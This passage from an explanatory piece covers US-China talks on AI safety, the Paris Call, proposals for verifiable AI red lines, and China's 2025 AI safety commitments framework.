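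Governments faced larger obstacles than differences in vocabulary. The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, and then held none for two years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that May to resume them. She thought the two countries were beginning to agree at least on the importance of AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expected geopolitical tension and domestic challenges to shape what China's new AI safety network could do.

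The American government under Trump openly rejects any international scheme to control AI, and a different word would probably not have changed its position. The Paris Call is rough evidence of this, since China and the United States did not sign it even though it does not use the phrase "red line". China responded more favorably to the Beijing scientists than to the Paris Call, but no government has adopted their five red lines.

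The scientists wrote at the end of the Venice statement that trusted ways of checking compliance had allowed states to commit to agreements in tense times before, and could do so again. They proposed public and private funding for research on such methods, including independent audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. On this view, a government hesitates because it can't tell whether its rival is cheating, and that problem would remain even if both sides used the same term in the same sense.

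Signing a call for red lines can fall well short of committing to enforce them, as events in Shanghai in July 2025 show. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a body under the industry ministry, signed the call for verifiable red lines. On 26 July, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, CAICT led the release of its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) at a conference session attended by Hinton, Yao, Bengio and several Chinese officials. The framework added frontier AI risks and international cooperation to the voluntary pledges that Chinese developers had made in December 2024.
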